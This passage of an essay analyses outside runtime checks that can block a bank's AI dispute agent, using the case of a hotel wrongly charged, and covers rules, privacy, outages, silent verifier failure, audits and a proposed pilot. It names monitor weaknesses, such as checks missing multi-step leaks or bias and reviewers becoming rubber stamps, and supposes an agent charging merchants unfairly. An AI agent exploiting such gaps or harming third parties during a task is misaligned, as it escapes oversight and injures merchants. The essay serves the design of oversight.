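Live checks are also poor at detecting patterns. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a check must consider the agent's earlier steps, since reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other is a leak. A check that has a record of earlier steps could detect that the agent never contacted the hotel, but it still wouldn't detect a pattern across many disputes, such as a bias towards fluent writers.

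### If the check worked

Somebody would have to decide what rules to enforce with a check that can stop any AI action. Mazzocchetti uses "ethics" to mean whatever constraints people have written into the system in advance, and doesn't claim to settle which ones are right. The same software that protects hotels could block lawful criticism of a government. Aegis makes its rules hard to change, which protects bad rules as much as good ones.

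Procedural rules are the safest starting point, because people who disagree about outcomes can often agree that both sides should be heard, that a decision needs a reason, and that someone should be able to appeal. Even these rules aren't neutral. Waiting three days for the hotel to reply is unfair to an honest customer who needs the money. Since the bank is best able to bear the wait, it could solve that case by crediting the customer from its own funds at once and charging the hotel only after the hotel has had a chance to reply.

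Privacy is a more technical problem, and technical measures can solve part of it. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that refusing unapproved actions doesn't limit how much data the checker sees. To apply the three-day rule, the service needs the amount, the merchant and the date the bank contacted it, but not the customer's name or the rest of the bill. Aegis uses a kind of mathematical proof to show that an action followed the rules without revealing the underlying data. However, detecting discrimination requires information about the people involved, which New York's auditors lacked when applicants didn't state their race or sex. Procedural rules are therefore suited to a live check, while tests for discrimination fit better in a later audit with tighter control over who sees the data.

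A shared check can also fail for every agent that uses it at once, because a secure design refuses all payments when the service is down. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. A service that held many banks' payment passwords would also attract thieves. Banks could reduce these risks by using several providers and having staff handle urgent cases by hand, though each extra provider needs its own supervision.

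Silent failure is worse than an outage because nobody reacts to it. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a component meant to verify their records verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. The outsider should therefore periodically send the service bad requests and confirm that it refuses them. Aegis would be a poor choice for the bank because it allows no administrator to intervene after a shutdown, so one false alarm could close the whole dispute service.

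Delay is a minor objection in this case. Even ten checks at 85 milliseconds each would add less than a second to a dispute that takes days. A voice agent has to answer without an awkward pause, so the company could check only payments and other serious actions.

The hardest objection to answer is that the bank's staff might stop thinking about fairness if somebody else does it for them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a person who approves actions under time pressure, with too much to read, may become a rubber stamp. Outside approval could have the same effect on a whole company, particularly if courts accepted it as a defence.

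*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a practical toolkit, which includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life and interview questions to find out whether those people have done it. The law should also treat a passed check as evidence that the bank took care, not as immunity. Fewer companies would then volunteer, because the check would be less valuable to them. That loss is worth accepting, since a check that mainly shields companies from the people they harm would defeat its purpose.

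### A version the bank could start with

A useful check could begin by covering only an AI agent's decisions to take money from someone who isn't part of the conversation. This wouldn't have to wait for AAL-4 or an act of Congress.

Card networks already set rules for disputes, which banks accept by contract. A network could require each bank with a dispute agent to place its payment password with an approved outside service. A committee of merchants, customers and banks would write rules giving the merchant three days to reply, requiring the bank to record a reason for its decision, and letting either side ask a person to review it. A bank could override a refusal in an emergency, but a named employee would have to sign, and the network would publish the number of overrides.

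The same committee could adopt Gujarat's payment system. Banks would pay into a pool according to how many disputes they handle, and the committee would assign auditors at random. Suppose an auditor examines 400 random disputes a year at each bank. If 10% of them were unfair by the committee's standards, the audit would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. At an hour per dispute and $100 an hour, that would cost $40,000. A second auditor could repeat 80 of the cases for another $8,000. Each bank's results would be public, and a major change to the agent would trigger a new test.

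Of the six questions, this arrangement would pass those on subject matter, timing and publicity, though only for one narrow kind of harm. It would do well on payment, because a bank couldn't pick or dismiss its auditor. It would only partly pass on control and power. Banks would sit on the committee and could override refusals, and the network earns money when people use their cards, which might lead it to favor customers over hotels.

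Every component exists in some form, but nobody has tried them together, so a pilot should come first. The network could have a randomly chosen half of the participating banks use the combined system, then compare the two halves on how often their agents wrongly charge merchants, how long customers wait and how many disputes go to staff. A family hotel that loses $240 has little hope of getting a pilot started alone, so large hotel chains and retailers would probably have to ask for it, because they have the most influence over card networks and the most money at stake.
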